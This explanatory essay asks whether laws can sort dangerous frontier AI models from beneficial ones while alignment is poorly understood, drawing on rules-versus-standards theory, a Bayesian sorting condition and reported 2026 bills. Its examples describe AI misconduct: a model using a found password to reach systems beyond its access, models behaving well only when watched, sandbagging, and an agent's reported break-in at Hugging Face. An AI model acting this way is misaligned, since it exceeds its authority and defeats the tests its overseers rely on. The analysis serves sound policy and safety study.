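# Can legislators write AI laws that tell dangerous systems from beneficial ones while alignment is poorly understood?

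## What the law is being asked to sort

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. A misaligned system pursues goals or uses methods they did not intend. Engineers and philosophers studied the subject first, and legislators took it up because a few companies now build general-purpose systems that write software, search for flaws in computer networks and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The most capable of these at any given time are called frontier models. Lawmakers in the European Union, several American states and the U.S. Congress have passed or proposed laws meant to keep the benefits of frontier models and stop the ones that could cause a catastrophe.

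A law meant to separate dangerous AI systems from beneficial ones can make two kinds of error. It can let a dangerous system through (a false clearance) or stop one that would have done good (a false block). A total ban would prevent all false clearances and total permission would prevent all false blocks, but keeping both errors low is harder because it requires a way to tell the two kinds of system apart before the harm occurs.

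### Three sources of danger

Capability is what a system can do if it tries. A model that cannot find a flaw in a bank's software cannot break into the bank that way, whatever its inclinations and whoever is using it. Two equally capable models may still differ in what they tend to do, for example if only one of them uses its skills without being asked. Harm can also come from how people use a system, even when it does what they intend, as when a model helps a customer make a nerve agent.

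So alignment and safety are not the same thing. The nerve-agent model may be perfectly aligned with its user (though not with a developer who forbade such help), and it is dangerous because it does what the user wants. A badly misaligned model with weak abilities is mostly a nuisance. Sorting by capability alone is also difficult, because finding a software flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to exploit it or repair it.

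The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the oversight of frontier models, distinguishes misuse from a model's own behavior. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with building weapons and, separately, a model's unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of human control. Real incidents are harder to classify. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent running its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. The breach began inside an internal test that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). People had asked for an attack of some sort, though presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted it to hit another company. The models were clearly capable of the breach, but investigators could reasonably differ on how much of the harm to attribute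 to the models' tendencies and how much to the people who set up the test.

### Why equal scores can hide unequal danger

Suppose a company is choosing between two AI models, A and B, to maintain its computers. Both complete 950 of 1,000 test tasks and get the same score on a test of hacking skill. When a task needs access that A lacks, A stops and asks for it. B usually does the same, but if it finds a password that somebody left in a file, it uses the password. None of the 1,000 tasks contains such a password, so the tests don't reveal the difference. On a real network, where people do leave passwords in files, B will eventually use one to enter a system it wasn't given access to, such as payroll.

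An inspector could search ordinary software for the offending instruction because a programmer wrote it, but nobody wrote B's habit. Developers make a modern language model by using an automatic procedure to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, first until the model predicts text well, and then so that it produces answers and actions that human raters or automatic graders score highly. The developers choose the examples and the scoring but do not specify the behavior itself, and more than one pattern of behavior can earn the same scores. For example, if a grader always checks, a model that asks before using a password scores the same as one that asks only when a grader is likely to check.

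That leaves testing, which samples only some situations. Suppose B misuses a password in one situation out of 10,000, and an evaluator tests it in 1,000 situations drawn at random from those it will meet in use. The evaluator has about a 90 percent chance (0.9999^1000) of seeing nothing wrong. If B then handles a million tasks a day, it will misuse a password about 100 times a day. More testing helps, but slowly. After *n* independent trials without a failure, a statistician can say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*, so ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

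Even this arithmetic is optimistic, because it assumes that the test situations resemble the real ones and that the model behaves the same way in both. A model with evaluation awareness, meaning it recognizes when it is or may be under test, can behave differently in tests than in real use, and running more of the same tests does not fix this. Nat Purser, who directs U.S. policy at an institute that favors compulsory audits of frontier developers, described the trend in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026): "It's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing."

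Legislators often act on imperfect tests, but in many fields they can at least say how imperfect the tests are. An insurer does not know which drivers will crash this year but has a good idea how many will. Frontier AI involves deep uncertainty, which is worse because the probabilities themselves are unknown or disputed. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, AP reports. President Donald Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a hoax, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Legislators have to vote without a record of past catastrophes that could settle the disagreement.

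### Bright lines, detailed rules and standards

Traffic law can state the same policy in three ways. "Nobody may drive faster than 50 kilometers an hour" is a bright-line rule, which depends on one or two facts that are easy to check. A schedule that allows cars 50 in dry weather and 40 in rain, and trucks 40 and 30, is a detailed rule. It also fixes everything in advance, but it treats many kinds of cases differently. "Drive safely" is a standard, a broad requirement whose meaning police and judges settle case by case.

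The three approaches require different knowledge. Legislators who set a bright line need one tolerable number and accept that it will be too low for some drivers and too high for others. Legislators who set a standard leave the hard question to somebody who will see the particular case, which is sensible if that person will be able to answer it. Legislators who write a schedule must know beforehand how danger varies with vehicle and weather. Engineers have this knowledge for roads because they have measured how far a loaded truck travels on wet asphalt before it stops. A comparable schedule for AI systems, with a lower limit for misaligned models, would require somebody who can determine whether a model is aligned.

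### The parts of a sorting law

A law that permits some systems and stops others has six parts, though its drafters may leave one or more of them to a regulator. The House's FRONTIER Act shows all six.

1. Coverage settles which systems and companies the law reaches. The bill relies on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model (here more than 10^26), together with the developer's revenue and spending. These are proxies, measurable facts that stand in for the danger the drafters care about.
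2. The definition of danger states what the law is against. In this case it is a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.
3. The test is the means of finding out whether the danger is present. Under the bill outside assessors review the largest developers' safety measures, using methods that the assessors propose and a federal official approves.
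4. The standard of acceptability fixes how much danger is too much. The bill's answer is that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk.
5. The decision-maker gives the verdict. Here that is chiefly an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body with a government license to judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk," as WLRN explains.
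6. Revision is how the law changes as knowledge does. The bill provides for a yearly review of the minimum requirements for developers' safety plans and a review of the size thresholds at least every two years.

The parts depend on one another. Weighing benefit against catastrophic risk requires an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is, and if the assessors' methods cannot produce one, careful wording of the standard will not make up for it. When the danger is misalignment, nearly all the difficulty is in the test.

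### Laws and bills in December 2026

The statutes in force so far come from Europe and the American states. The EU AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. California and New York have enacted frontier-model laws. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), federal drafters borrowed heavily from those laws and also drew on a similar Illinois bill, the only one of the three to require third-party audits. The Illinois bill was still waiting for the governor's signature in June, but by September the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was counting Illinois among the states with frontier safety laws, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

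Congress has passed nothing comparable. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and it was referred to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Saxena reported that Obernolte said in September he hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote was possible in December. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has begun to rework the bill and may advance it without Obernolte. A summary of the new version came out on November 19. According to Broadband Breakfast, the revision would let stricter state laws stand, whereas the July text would have barred states from adding their own substantive obligations in the areas it covers.

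The Senate has been no quicker. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that negotiations on a safety bill between Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, stalled in late September. By November, Cruz was speaking of common ground in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes how Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their own bill to have the government assess AI systems.

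| Law or bill | Jurisdiction | Main device | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | European Union | Duties on model providers, heavier where there is "systemic risk" | In force; these duties have applied since August 2025 |
| SB 53 | California | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | Enacted September 2025; in force |
| RAISE Act | New York | Safety plans, incident reports | Enacted December 2025 |
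| SB 315 | Illinois | As in California and New York, plus third-party audits | Passed the legislature in May 2026; Trahan's office counted it as state law by September |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | U.S. House | Assessment by licensed private bodies | Introduced July 2026; in committee, with a revised text to come |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | U.S. Senate | Federal program to assess and monitor AI systems | Introduced September 2025; no floor vote |
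| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | U.S. House | Duty to keep a means of shutdown; federal power to order its use | Introduced July 2026; in committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | U.S. House and Senate | Ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced development until a new agency exists | Introduced in both chambers September 2026 |
| Cruz–Klobuchar negotiations | U.S. Senate | Developers' responsibility for mitigating harms, in reported drafts | Stalled; no agreed bill |

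Since the election, Congress has held hearings on AI but no floor vote on any of these bills. The closest it came was on November 9, when the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a permitting bill with provisions on data centers' electricity (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). On December 1, a House subcommittee held a hearing titled "Innovation at Work" on AI's benefits (House Science Committee, *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing*, 2026). The next day, members of an Oversight subcommittee suggested that existing law might be enough to deal with AI-driven cyberattacks (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*). The House Homeland Security Committee has scheduled a hearing on frontier AI and encryption, *Not If, But When*, for December 10.

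Bills not passed before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. AP reported on December 4 that there was no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into final legislation. Trump, who has resisted measures that might hinder the industry, will keep his veto. Much of the drafting is therefore still open.

The drafters face two questions that public debate tends to conflate. The first is whether a law can sort AI systems by alignment, so that an aligned model gets a permit and a misaligned one does not. If it can't, the second question is whether a long statute that distinguishes systems by size, skill, use or safeguards would still stop more of the dangerous ones, or block fewer of the good ones, than a very short rule.

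## When extra detail in a rule is worth having

To keep poisons out of rivers, a legislature can list the substances nobody may dump (a rule), or it can ban the dumping of anything hazardous and leave the courts to decide later what that covers (a standard). *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats timing as the difference between the two. Either way, somebody has to find out which substances are hazardous, and the form of the law determines who does it and how many times.

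Suppose the study behind the list costs $1 million and each courtroom inquiry under the general ban costs $20,000. The list becomes the cheaper law after 50 cases, and sooner if we count what factory owners would otherwise spend on their own chemists. Owners who can look up the answer also tend to behave better, since they are less likely to dump something harmful by mistake or give up something harmless out of fear. Rules therefore suit situations that recur, while standards suit situations so varied that any one of them is rare. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) recommended fixed disposal rules for dry cleaners, who are numerous, small and poorly equipped to study solvents. For a chemical that hardly anyone uses, a legislature might pay to settle questions that never come up. The value of the extra detail depends on how often people face the choice, which can be very often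 even where lawsuits are few.

Frontier models look like the rare case, because few companies release them and each new model differs from the one before. On this theory, a broad standard seems better for them, at least at first. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend starting with broad standards for frontier AI and moving toward rules later.

A standard ordinarily works because people predict how a court will judge them and adjust their behavior, but this gives little protection if the harm is a catastrophe. A legislature can address this by requiring a permit, so that an official decides before a model is released. Kaplow notes that the distinction between settling the law before and after people act may then no longer matter. The remaining choice would be whether to decide for a whole class of models or for one model at a time.

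A more serious problem is that the theory assumes a government can buy the information it needs. A government can commission a study of solvents, but it is hard to name a study that would settle whether a model is aligned. A judge who takes up the question three years later will face the same lack of a method. Waiting helps only if more is learned in the meantime, and Kaplow observed that courts often announce a precedent with little more information than they had at the start.

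### How finely to distinguish

Rules and standards can each be simple or complex. A tax code settles many distinctions in advance, while a court that hears a small negligence claim may look at only two or three facts. Kaplow treated the number of distinctions a law draws separately from when its content is decided, and modeled the number of distinctions in *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules* (1995).

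| | Few distinctions | Many distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| Content settled in advance | Nobody may release a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train | A schedule of limits that vary with a model's size, skills, users and safeguards |
| Content settled case by case | "Release no unreasonably dangerous model," which a court applies by looking at one test score | The same sentence, which a court applies after months of inquiry into the model's training, abilities and users |

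Finer distinctions allow better control. If every pollutant carries the same fine, based on the average harm, the fine is too high for the mild ones and too low for the worst. Separate fines correct this, but officials have to write them, courts have to apply them, and polluters have to learn which one applies to them. Many won't bother. Kaplow gives the example of complicated rules about which roads trucks may use when they carry hazardous goods. Most drivers never carry such goods and ignore the rules, but the rules can still work because specialist haulers study them closely. So widespread ignorance of a law doesn't prove that it is too complex. Neither does high total spending on compliance, which may only mean that many people's choices depend on the details.

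Frontier developers resemble the specialist haulers. They can afford lawyers, and reading even a very long statute costs a trivial amount compared with training a model. The problem is enforcement. Kaplow points out that if officials will assign acts to legal categories largely at random, the result is much the same as if the law had never drawn the distinction. Without a reliable test of alignment, a special tier for misaligned models would likewise make little difference.

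Some legal theorists distrust fine distinctions for a different reason. *The Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules* defends traditional rules of thumb against administrative expertise because officials' motives and cognitive powers are themselves open to suspicion. The argument concerns private disputes and only partly applies to AI. Suspicion of officials is just as reasonable with AI, but the paper also recommends judging conduct by outcomes rather than inputs, which works best when a court can remedy the outcome afterwards.

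### Clear, easy to apply and matched to the purpose

Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) divides precision into three qualities. A rule is transparent if everyone it addresses understands its words the same way, accessible if they can apply it to a real situation without much trouble, and congruent if the results match the policy behind it. Diver suggested that these could be measured by giving a sample of people hypothetical cases. The rule is more transparent the more they agree with one another, and more congruent the more they agree with the rule's author. The time they take is a sign of how accessible it is.

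Clarity, ease of use and fit with a rule's purpose conflict with each other. Diver imagined an official who wants airline pilots to retire when the risk of keeping them outweighs the cost of replacing them. The official could ground everyone at 60, which is clear but grounds many healthy pilots and may leave some unfit younger ones flying. A ban on pilots who pose an "unreasonable risk of an accident" sounds closer to the purpose, but examiners would read it in different ways. Detailed tables of age, experience, eyesight, blood pressure and other factors might separate safe pilots from unsafe ones quite well, but they would be difficult to use. Adding exceptions leads to the same problems. An exemption for the "reasonably healthy" is vague, and one for pilots who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying.

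In 1959 the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration set an age limit of 60 for airline pilots, while conceding that the available data did not identify a particular age at which a pilot becomes a hazard. The pilots' union fought the rule before the agency, in the courts and in Congress, which eventually ordered a medical study. The study panel found no convincing medical evidence for 60 or any other specific age. It still recommended keeping the rule, because none of the many medical and simulator tests it examined predicted a pilot's loss of function well enough to replace age.

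Diver defended the result, though without much enthusiasm. By then 500 to 1,000 airline pilots were reaching 60 each year, and training a replacement cost about $250,000, so the rule could cost up to $250 million a year in training alone. But under individual screening, some passengers would fly with pilots whose problems had gone undetected. Medicine had improved a good deal since 1959, but this helped less than one might expect. Researchers had also learned how many mental functions safe flying requires, and for several of these they still had no better indicator than age.

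The parallel with alignment is close, except that legislators who pick a proxy for misalignment have no data like the panel's. The panel could conclude from actuarial and epidemiological data that the chance of incapacity rises as pilots get older.

Diver also explained why licensing laws tend to be vaguer than prohibitions. A prohibition states what the public must not do, but an official deciding whether to grant a license has to predict how the applicant will behave, and a simple formula is likely to predict badly. Diver's example was the Comptroller of the Currency, who decides which new national banks may open. In the 1970s the Comptroller received about 120 applications a year and judged them on broad factors such as management and community need. The office's economists tried to build better predictive models, with discouraging results. Senate committee staff found that internal reviewers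 often disagreed and that several of the office's economic projections had been far off.

Diver thought vagueness was a rational response to these conditions, but the approval rates suggest a less favorable view of it. The Comptroller approved 18 percent of applications in 1967, 66 percent in 1973, 45 percent in 1977 and 88 percent in 1980. Economic conditions explain some of the variation, but changes in policy clearly played a part, and the broad factors did little to restrain them. If officials cannot make a prediction, giving them discretion does not enable them to make it. A permit office for frontier models would have similarly few cases and would have to make a harder prediction.

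The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, called the right amount of detail in a rule an "elusive optimum." A little algebra makes that optimum easier to find for a law that sorts dangerous systems from beneficial ones.

### The sorting condition

Suppose that every model is either dangerous or beneficial. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *H* the loss from a false clearance and *B* the loss from a false block. A regulator who releases every model loses *pH* per model on average, and one who blocks every model loses (1 − *p*)*B*. Without a test, releasing is better when *pH* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as

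*p*/(1 − *p*) < *B*/*H*.

The left side is the odds that a model is dangerous. A 2 percent chance, for example, means odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.0204. The right side, *B*/*H*, is how bad a false block is relative to a false clearance. If a false clearance is 100 times as bad, *B*/*H* is 0.01. The odds in this example are higher than that, so the regulator should block everything.

A test flags a share *s* of dangerous models (its detection rate) and a share *f* of beneficial models (its false-alarm rate). By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*), and a flag multiplies them by *s*/*f*.

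A test is worth having only if it changes what the regulator does. If the odds stay above *B*/*H* even after a pass, the regulator should block the models that pass as well. If the odds stay below *B*/*H* even after a flag, the regulator should release the flagged ones. Sorting beats both blanket rules only when the two results land on opposite sides:

[*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*) < *B*/*H* < [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × *s*/*f*.

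In an example with 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous (*p* = 2 percent), and a test wrongly flags 98 of the 980 beneficial ones (*f* = 10 percent). The table gives the average total loss in units of *B*.

| Loss from a false clearance | Release all | Block all | Sort, *s* = 40% | Sort, *s* = 80% | Sort, *s* = 96% | Sorting is best when *s* exceeds about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *H* = 10*B* | 200 | 980 | 218 | 138 | 106 | 49% |
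| *H* = 100*B* | 2,000 | 980 | 1,298 | 498 | 178 | 56% |
| *H* = 1,000*B* | 20,000 | 980 | 12,098 | 4,098 | 898 | 96% |

In the first case, where *H* = 100*B*, the better blanket rule is to block everything, for a loss of 980. A test that catches 80 percent of the dangerous models misses four, for a loss of 400, and wrongly blocks 98 beneficial ones, bringing the total to 498. A test that catches only 40 percent misses 12 and wrongly blocks the same 98, for a total of 1,298, so the regulator would do better to ignore it and block everything. The test has to catch more than about 56 percent of the dangerous models to improve on blocking everything.

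If clearing a dangerous model is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a beneficial one, the 80 percent test is far too weak. The four dangerous models it misses would do more harm than blocking all 980 beneficial ones. The test would have to catch about 96 percent of dangerous models to be better than blocking every model.

When *H* = 10*B*, releasing everything becomes the better blanket rule. The 80 percent test still improves on it, because blocking the flagged models prevents 160*B* of harm from 16 dangerous models and loses 98*B* of benefit from 98 beneficial ones. The 40 percent test stops only eight dangerous models, which prevents 80*B* of harm for the same 98*B* loss, so a regulator using that test should release even the flagged models.

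A flag is weak evidence of danger in all three rows. With the 80 percent test, the regulator blocks 114 models, of which 16 are dangerous, so roughly six of every seven blocked models would have done good. Blocking them is still right when *H* = 10*B*.

False alarms matter more than the debate about detection suggests, particularly where release is the default. With *H* = 10*B*, the detection rate has to be at least 4.9 times the false-alarm rate. A test with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent must therefore catch 49 percent of dangerous models, and one with a rate of 20 percent must catch 98 percent. If the false-alarm rate is even a little above 20 percent, no detection rate is high enough. The requirement is looser where blocking is the default. With *H* = 100*B*, even a test that flags half of all beneficial models is worth using if it catches about 76 percent of the dangerous ones.

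Running the test also has a cost. In the middle row, sorting at 80 percent saves 482 compared with blocking everything, or just under half of *B* per model. If assessors, paperwork and delay cost more than that, the blanket rule is again the better choice. Kaplow and Diver were concerned with these administrative costs.

As a test gets weaker, *s* falls toward *f* and both multipliers approach 1, until the regulator learns nothing from the result. A weak test therefore favors a blanket rule, but whether that rule should permit or ban every system depends only on *p* and *B*/*H*. The unreliability of alignment tests isn't enough to justify either leaving developers alone or imposing a ban. Both conclusions also require a claim about how common dangerous systems are and how much harm they would do, and people who agree about the tests can disagree about that.

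Evaluation awareness can make a test worse than uninformative. If dangerous models recognize the test and behave well during it, while harmless models make mistakes that get them flagged, the test can flag dangerous models less often than harmless ones (*s* < *f*). A pass then raises the odds that a model is dangerous. An average detection rate can also be misleading. The models that could do the most damage may be the ones best able to recognize a test, in which case a test that catches 80 percent of dangerous models overall could miss most of the expected harm.

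The same condition applies to every extra tier in a detailed statute. Suppose drafters propose one set of duties for models that score above 70 on some examination and another for those below. The extra tier is worth having if a score above 70 indicates a difference in the likelihood or size of harm that is large enough to justify different duties. Otherwise, it makes the statute longer without improving control.

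### When nobody knows the odds

The worked example took *p* to be 2 percent, but nobody knows the real figure, and *H* is hardly better known. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, divides such cases by whether the uncertainty has bounds. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, an agency should adopt it even without knowing where in that range the benefits fall. The same break-even analysis can be applied to the sorting condition. With *H* = 100*B* and *f* = 10 percent, a test with *s* = 80 percent makes sorting the best policy for any *p* between about 0.12 and 4.3 percent. At *s* = 40 percent the range shrinks to between 0.25 and 1.5 percent, and at 95 percent it widens to between about 0.1 and 15 percent. With a better test, then, people who disagree widely about the danger can still agree on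 the policy.

Break-even analysis fails when the disagreement is wider than the band. Sunstein calls it essentially arbitrary to treat every possibility as equally likely in that case. The result depends on how the possibilities are divided. With two possibilities, safe and dangerous, the chance of danger is one half. Splitting "dangerous" into misuse and misalignment raises it to two thirds without any new evidence.

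Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, denies that there is any special problem. People can refuse a bet, but they still have to make decisions, such as whether to cross a street, and every decision implies a probability. On this view, a legislature that blocks all models when *H* = 100*B* has in effect put *p* above 1 percent, and it would do better to state its number and defend it. This is a valuable discipline, but a probability inferred from a decision is not evidence for that decision. Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, in which a political scientist could be pressed into giving odds that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on them. Phillips-Robins also concedes that calculations built on tiny probabilities of enormous losses need a qualitative argument beside them. In the sorting condition,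 as *H* grows without limit, the required detection rate approaches 100 percent and blocking everything becomes right at any value of *p* above zero, so anyone could justify a total block by supplying a large enough *H*.

Other decision rules don't use *p* at all. Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely the bullet is, B seems the sensible choice. John Rawls, whose theory of justice made the rule famous, thought it reasonable when the probabilities are unknown or very uncertain, the chooser cares little for gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the alternatives have outcomes one can hardly accept. Gardiner added that the threat must be credible, since otherwise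 the rule could require action against any imagined threat.

The condition about gains is the difficult one for AI. Someone who expects frontier models to produce better medicines will not agree that the gains matter little, and maximin ignores them completely. Suppose a blocked model counts as zero, a released beneficial one as a gain of *B* and a released dangerous one as a loss of *H*. The worst result of blocking is then zero, and the worst result of any test that ever misses is a loss, so maximin prefers a total ban to a test that catches 99.9 percent of dangerous models. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, likely to reduce well-being, but he allows exceptions. One is when the worst cases are very bad and also not improbable, though ordinary cost-benefit analysis may recommend eliminating those anyway. In a later essay, he adds that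 trying to eliminate one worst case may create other, equally uncertain risks.

The precautionary principle is a relative of maximin that has spread widely in environmental law. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* describes it as advice to avoid steps that create a risk of harm until clear evidence shows they are safe. Some versions are so weak that no reasonable person could object to them, while strong ones would overturn most regulatory practice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one motive for the principle is that governments have often ignored early warnings, with harmful results. Critics reply that it gives no guidance, is redundant, or is irrational. They say it gives no guidance because precautions carry risks too. If a blocked model would have found flaws in hospital software before criminals did, blocking it also creates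 a risk of harm, so the strong principle seems to forbid both blocking the model and allowing it. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, therefore wants regulators to weigh risks against one another instead of considering them one at a time.

Applied to alignment, the strong version allows release once clear evidence establishes that a system is safe. If no test can supply that evidence, what looks like a temporary burden of proof is an indefinite ban. Some people would welcome such a ban, but a legislature ought to know that it is voting for one.

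Minimax regret counts the gains that maximin ignores. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best option available in the same circumstances, and the chooser picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Releasing a dangerous model brings a regret of *H*, and blocking a beneficial one brings a regret of *B*. Sorting brings an average regret of (1 − *s*)*H* if the models are dangerous and *fB* if they are not. It therefore beats blocking only when (1 − *s*)*H* is less than *B*. With *H* = 100*B*, the test must catch more than 99 percent of dangerous models, whereas 56 percent was enough for a regulator who knew that *p* was 2 percent. With *H* = 10*B*, it must catch more than 90 percent, whereas 49 percent was enough for the regulator who knew *p*. Much of the catch rate a regulator requires is therefore needed only because the regulator doesn't know how common dangerous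 models are.

The usual objection to minimax regret is that irrelevant options can change the answer. Suppose release is worth +10 if the models are safe and −8 if they are dangerous, and blocking is worth zero either way. The largest regret is 8 for release and 10 for blocking, so the rule selects release. Now a committee member proposes a crash program to harden every network in the country, worth −20 if the models are safe and +5 if they are dangerous. This raises the best attainable result in the dangerous case to +5, so the largest regret for release rises to 13, while blocking stays at 10. The rule now selects blocking because of a proposal that everyone has rejected. This is awkward in a legislature, where anybody can propose an amendment.

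Regulators could instead prefer the mistake they can still correct. A regulator can lift a block next year, but a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. Suppose *H* = 100*B*, the current test catches 60 percent of dangerous models with 10 percent false alarms, and each year of delay loses a tenth of *B* for every beneficial model. Sorting 1,000 models now leads to a loss of 898*B*. If a test that catches 90 percent arrives next year, waiting for it and then sorting reduces the loss to about 386*B*. If it doesn't arrive, the regulator has to keep blocking all the models, and the loss is 980*B*. On these figures, waiting is worthwhile if the better test has more than about a 14 percent chance of arriving.

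The weak point is the 14 percent, since the chance of a scientific advance may be as obscure as *p*. Sunstein notes that delay can lead to many deaths, and that the missing information that is a reason to delay also prevents anyone from calculating how much harm delay will do. Waiting also may not produce the missing knowledge. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, thinks that some harm is inevitable while society learns about new AI applications, and would rely on rules for particular uses, with redress and insurance for the harm that occurs. This is plausible for mistakes that a company can pay for, but much less so for a disaster that would bankrupt both the developer and its insurer, which is the kind of loss that makes *H* large.

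### Detail that pays without sorting

The analysis so far has treated law as a way to decide which models are released. Laws also change what people do before that decision, and a defender of detailed statutes can fairly say that the sorting condition leaves this out. With *H* = 100*B*, releasing everything becomes better than blocking everything once *p* drops below about 1 percent. If a law made developers careful enough to reduce the share of dangerous models from 2 percent to 0.9 percent, releasing 1,000 models would cause a total loss of 900*B*, against 991*B* for blocking them, even if officials couldn't tell one model from another.

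The reply is sound, but only for conduct that developers understand and control. A fine for releasing a misaligned model gives a developer a reason to try harder but no method for aligning the model. If developers can't tell which of their models are misaligned, they may release fewer models of every kind, or look less hard for evidence of misalignment. But every developer knows how to avoid a fine for leaving the weights on an unprotected server, so a detailed rule there is useful and easy to write. Diver expected clear rules to be most valuable where offenses are harmful and easy to conceal, as with unsafe transport of dangerous chemicals. Careless security in a private laboratory seems to fit that description.

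Detailed duties can also give the government information. Kaplow argues that self-reporting tends to be efficient when the people reporting can learn the facts much more cheaply than the government can. This is true of developers for many facts about their own systems, such as what a model was doing when an incident began, even if they understand the cause no better than anyone else. A statute that specifies which incidents a company must report, to whom and within how many days won't separate dangerous systems from beneficial ones when it takes effect, but it may make a better test possible later. Kaplow also warns that some people will gather information only to find out how best to describe what they have already done.

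A list of specific duties also narrows the dispute over blame after an accident. If the law requires only "reasonable care", a court has to work out what a careful developer would have done, in a field where practice changes by the month. That uncertainty can make companies too cautious, as the threat of malpractice suits may do with doctors, though if it is great enough it can also make them too careless. But the law should probably not exempt earlier releases when a danger is discovered later. Kaplow reasons that a product a regulator finds to be dangerous was probably dangerous all along, and that companies expecting an exemption for past investments will invest too much in such products. A promise to exempt every model released before a certain date would reward developers for rushing to meet it.

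Extra detail in a rule can also make testing less effective. Kaplow notes that greater precision can backfire in areas such as tax evasion, because people who know exactly what the law covers can arrange their affairs to avoid it. Similarly, a developer who knows the exact questions in an alignment test can train a model to answer them, deliberately or not. The test then detects a smaller share of dangerous systems, even though no one has broken the law. Drafters might therefore specify what developers must secure, record and report, but let examiners change their questions.

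## How well misalignment can be detected

To apply the sorting condition to alignment, a regulator needs a test's detection rate and its false-alarm rate. Four kinds of evidence might supply those rates. Evaluators can stage situations in which a model could misbehave, let auditors search for a deliberately planted flaw, examine the model's internal computations, or read records of what it did in real use. Capability tests are easier to interpret than any of these, and the reason helps explain why alignment is hard to test.

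### What a capability test can settle

In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported how a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practicing attacks. The model completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, 2026). Three successes are enough to show that the model can complete the second range, whatever it suspected about the exercise, because it could not have completed the range without the ability to break into the network.

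Failing a capability test is much weaker evidence than passing one. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts will fail five times in a row about 17 percent of the time (0.7^5), so an evaluator who stops after five attempts may wrongly conclude that it can't do the task. A model may also fail because it was allowed too few tokens, the small chunks of text that it reads and writes. UK AISI limited some of its tests to 2.5 million tokens, although it had used up to 100 million in experiments and thought that larger budgets could improve performance. A model may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. A capability test therefore gives only a lower limit on what a model can do, and a law that clears models for failing one could clear some that have the capability.

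Still, capability is easier to test than alignment in one respect, because an evaluator can tell a model to attack the range and watch how far it gets. Telling a model to misbehave would show only that it follows instructions. A regulator wants to know whether the model would misbehave unasked, and approval requires evidence that it would not, even in situations nobody has tried. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls alignment an evidence-of-absence problem and concludes that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance for a general-purpose system, since its possible inputs are effectively unlimited. Aviation engineers also have to show an absence of failures, and they aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. But they have long records and well-defined ways for a part to fail, and Navaie points out that alignment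 researchers have neither.

### Staged situations

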